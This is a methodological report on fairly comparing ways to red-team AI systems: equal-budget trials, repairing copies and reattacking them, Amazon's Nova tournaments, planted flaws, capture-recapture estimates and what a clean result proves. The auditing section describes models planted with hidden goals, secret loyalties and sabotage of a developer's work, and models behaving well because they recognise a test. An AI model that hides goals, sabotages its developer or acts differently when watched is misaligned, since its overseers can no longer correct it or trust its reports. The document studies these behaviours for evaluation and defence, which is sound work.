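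Comparing the methods by money spent is fairer than comparing them by number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues, who tested human and automated attackers on 12 defences, point out that a program often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, at a very different cost per attempt.

The organisers would record how long each group took to find its first universal jailbreak, how many distinct vulnerabilities it found and how severe they were. Luck has a large effect on the time to the first jailbreak. If two methods are equally good and jailbreaks turn up at random, there is still a two-thirds chance that one method will take at least twice as long as the other. An experiment would need about 33 independent teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real twofold difference, and eight or nine to detect a fourfold one. It would need more if some teams ran out of money before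 finding anything.

Counting distinct vulnerabilities requires a rule for when two reports describe the same one. A practical rule is to count two reports as one vulnerability if a single repair stops both, though the organisers can apply it only after making the repairs. If nobody wins the bounty, most of its budget remains unspent, so the organisers should report both the money they offered and the money they paid.

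*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each for at least ten hours of work and compared them with several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS. They counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's runs. The better of its two versions found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall.

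The ranking depended on the scoring, which added points for technical difficulty. On severity alone, the overall winner would have come fourth. That person had also explored the network from outside before the researchers supplied a machine to work from. Budgets differed even for equal hours, since a full 16-hour run of the better version of ARTEMIS cost $944, less than half of one professional's fee. The study had too few participants for a useful test of statistical significance, and it didn't include a bug bounty.

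The totals also omit differences in what people and programs found. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that required a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

Automated attackers also need repeated testing, although it is easier to do with them. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs and recommends at least 30 for each combination of model and target. It estimates that even 30 runs give only about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between success rates of 50% and 86%. In its tests, Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of runs and Claude in 61%. Part of that gap arose because Claude's servers were sometimes overloaded and the test software didn't retry.

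An equal-budget experiment would still compare the methods on only one system and at one budget. Experts might outperform the other methods on a heavily defended model but add almost nothing on a weakly defended one, so the organisers should repeat the experiment on both. Freezing the system also favours patient attackers, because a real developer would ban accounts and fix flaws while the attacks were under way.

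### Repairing copies and attacking them again

The group that finds the most flaws may not provide the most useful findings for repairs. To test this, engineers could make several copies of the system and repair each with a different group's findings, using the same method. Another copy would get an equal amount of extra training on unrelated examples, to show how much of any improvement comes from training in general. The engineers would adjust all the copies to block the same share of harmless requests, and new members of every group would then attack each copy.

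The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of blocked tasks on which the new attackers succeed.

| Copy repaired with findings from | Fresh experts | Fresh bounty hunters | Fresh automated attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Experts | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| Bounty hunters | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Automated attackers | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| A random third of each group's findings | 35% | 25% | 25% |

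A developer who tested only with automated attackers would choose the fourth copy, which cuts those attackers' success rate from 70% to 10%. But that repair lowers the other groups' success rates by only ten points each. Repairs based on the bounty hunters' findings help most against the other groups, cutting the experts' success rate by 20 points and the automated attackers' by 25. If real attackers can choose any method, the mixed copy is the safest, because its highest attack success rate is 35%, compared with at least 45% for every other copy.

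*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised study with a similar logic. Some workers wrote questions that fooled a model, and others wrote questions without seeing one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on a varied collection of unfamiliar ones. A system could therefore score well in every column of a table like the one above while getting worse at ordinary work, so the organisers should test ordinary work too.

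The repair method could also change the ranking. In *Rapid Response*, a filter that matches patterns in the text was among the best defences after seeing one example of each attack, but it lost more of its advantage on variants of those attacks than a retrained classifier did. A group whose findings are all alike would look better if the engineers used such a filter and the testers replayed old attacks.

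Cost is the main drawback. Five copies and three groups require 15 rounds of attack on top of the original three, and 18 rounds at $100,000 each come to $1.8 million. Fresh attackers may also be hard to find if Gray Swan's chief executive is right that the pool is shrinking. The fresh automated attacker should be built differently from the old one, since a new run of the old one may share the style of the attacks used in the repair.

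### Amazon's tournaments

Amazon has run the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition with repeated rounds of attack and repair. Five university teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants, all based on the same model with 8 billion parameters. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes three tournaments, which began in January 2025, and a final.

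Each tournament had 5,000 conversations, 200 between every attacker and every defender. An attacker won a conversation if the assistant wrote insecure code or helped with a cyberattack. A scanning program checked the code, and three security experts voted on the remaining conversations. From the second tournament on, attackers also got 200 unscored conversations with each defender beforehand, so that adaptive programs could adjust.

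The scoring discouraged attackers from repeating similar attacks and defenders from sacrificing usefulness for safety. Amazon multiplied an attacker's success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. It multiplied a defender's success rate by the fourth power of the fraction of the original model's usefulness it kept. In the first tournament, one defender withstood 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.7% of its usefulness, so its score was 87.1 × 0.747⁴, or about 27. Another withstood only 50.3% of attacks but lost no usefulness, so it scored 50.3.

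| | First tournament | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations the average defender withstood | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Attacks that obtained insecure code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Other attacks that obtained help with a cyberattack | 587 | 237 | 178 |

Sahai and colleagues conclude that the defenders became consistently safer, particularly against attacks like those they had already seen. The defenders' help with cyberattacks fell sharply, but attackers were also concentrating more on insecure code. The overall attack success rate barely changed, which could mean that the defenders improved little or that the attackers improved almost as fast. Amazon could test which explanation is right by saving every version, then running the third tournament's attackers against the first tournament's defenders and the first tournament's attackers against the third tournament's defenders.

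The teams' rankings changed a lot between rounds. The organisers think this is because defenders trained on whatever had beaten them, so the best attackers in one round supplied the most training data for the next. This also gave teams a reason to save their best attacks. Amazon suggests holding tournaments more often and basing rankings on several of them. The results can't be used to compare automated attackers with people, because human experts attacked the assistants only in the final. The competition also had no bounty.

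### Planting known flaws

Organisers could also plant flaws in a system and count how many each method finds. This measures coverage directly, because they have the full list of flaws. They might plant 20 in the pharmacy's chatbot, for example by leaving one language or one kind of document out of the classifier's training. If experts found 14 and automated attackers found 12, their coverage would be 70% and 60%.

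Existing tests planted bad behaviour in the model itself, not gaps in its safeguards. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, and three teams found it. People can take each test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible.

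Anthropic therefore gave the same model to an AI investigator. The investigator found the goal in 13% of runs, or in 42% when the company combined the findings of many investigators. Another agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them. Because the test included only ten behaviours, the agent's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

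In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in four models. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded about 85% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but only about 31% of the time on models trained on example conversations. Stronger adversarial training against confessing also made the behaviours harder to find. Researchers comparing the methods fairly should therefore plant each flaw in several ways, because otherwise one method may win only because the planting technique suits it.

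The organisers also need to include some clean systems, to count false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. A human auditor, working with an automated one, sorted all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this was lost when it averaged over about 2,100 transcripts. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, because the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide, and small enough that tossing a coin for each model would sort all five correctly one time in 32.

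Software testers have long planted bugs by making small changes to a program, then checked whether their tests detect them. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that this gives the best estimate of how many defects remain, and that the planted bugs can be as realistic as real ones. Nobody has shown the same for AI models. Organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so the experiment would not measure how well a method discovers new kinds.

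### Estimating what nobody found

Organisers can also estimate the total number of vulnerabilities without planting any, by using the overlap between two teams' findings, as with the pharmacy's chatbot. If one team finds 40 vulnerabilities, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so an estimated 42 remain.

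El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested this formula and five others in simulated inspections of software. The best for deciding whether to inspect again was a version by Chapman that corrects for small samples:

(40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 97

It also works when the teams' findings don't overlap, where the simple formula divides by zero. The uncertainty is still large, with a 95% range here of about 65 to 129.

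Both formulas assume that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find. Suppose the system really has 140, of which 40 are easy and 100 are hard. Each team independently finds half the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones. On average, each finds 30, and they share ten easy ones and one hard one. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 11, or about 82. Together the teams have found 49 different vulnerabilities, so they appear to have found 60% of the total when they have found 35%.

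El-Emam and Laitenberger saw similar underestimates in their simulations, where Chapman's estimate was typically 57% to 93% too low when inspectors rarely found the same defect. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that overlap gives underestimates, and improved the estimates with a correction factor drawn from experience, which AI developers don't yet have.

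The error can go the other way if the teams look in different places. If experts concentrate on biology and automated attackers on prompt injection, they'll find almost none of the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be far too high. The organisers should therefore calculate the overlap between teams that use the same method, or within one kind of weakness.

A developer can also use a bounty with many entrants to estimate the chance that the next successful attack will reveal a new technique. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a search for new species, where the rare species already seen provide most of the information about those still unseen. Suppose a bounty has received 200 successful attacks, and 20 of them each used a technique seen in no other attack. The chance that the next success will reveal a new technique is roughly 20/200, or 10%. If only two attacks had used a unique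 technique, the chance would be about 1%, and the developer might get more from hiring different attackers than from keeping the bounty open.

### What a failed search proves

Suppose a group searches for 3,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. If jailbreaks turn up at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when λT is about 3, so the limit is about 3/3,000, or one jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

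Even if the true rate were at the upper limit of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, ten attackers each working 40 hours a week would spend 1,600 hours in four weeks and have an 80% chance of success. The calculation also assumes that every hour of testing is equally likely to produce a jailbreak. If beginners with no chance of success spent 2,900 of the 3,000 hours and experts spent 100, the limit for experts would be one jailbreak per 33 hours. It also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. If the developer replaced the classifier halfway through, only 1,500 hours would apply to the final version, and the limit would rise to one jailbreak per 500 hours.

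*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how much evidence a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, provides that a model is safe. If a risky model gives a harmful answer to 1% of test prompts and a safer one to 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from the safer model, so it is good evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model. If the risky model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the safer model's is half that, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts is less than twice as likely from the safer model. These figures assume independent trials, so they don't hold if the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason.

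The same reasoning applies to a whole red-teaming campaign. If a campaign would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, it is nine times as likely to fail on a strong system as on a weak one. If it would break 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail on a strong system, even though it is just as good at breaking weak ones. Organisers could estimate both percentages by running each method on copies of a system with and without planted flaws.

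### Records that companies would have to publish

Developers could support many of these comparisons by publishing better records of the tests they already run.

| Record | Why a comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Every campaign, registered before it starts | Reveals results that a company might not announce |
| The system's version and the date of each change | Shows which hours apply to the same system |
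| What the testers could see and do | Helps separate skill from access |
| Time, task and result of every attempt, with a code for each attacker | Gives success rates per attempt and per task, and separates experts' hours from beginners' |
| A code for each technique | Allows outsiders to count distinct findings and overlaps |
| The judge's error rates for each model and method | Corrects the measured success rates |
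| Money, computing and staff hours | Allows comparison at equal cost |
| Date of each repair, result of the retest, and false positives | Shows how well and how quickly the repair worked |

Summaries can't replace the records of individual attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that researchers often can't correct an unfair comparison afterwards without very detailed logs, and it reports new experiments that were needed because the existing ones weren't enough. Registering experiments in advance has a precedent in medicine, where, according to Kaur, failures such as thalidomide led to larger, preregistered trials.

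None of these records needs to contain a working prompt. Without the prompts, outsiders would have to trust the technique codes, and a company could make its coverage look better by splitting one technique into five or merging five into one. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could assign the codes, since they can see confidential material without publishing it.
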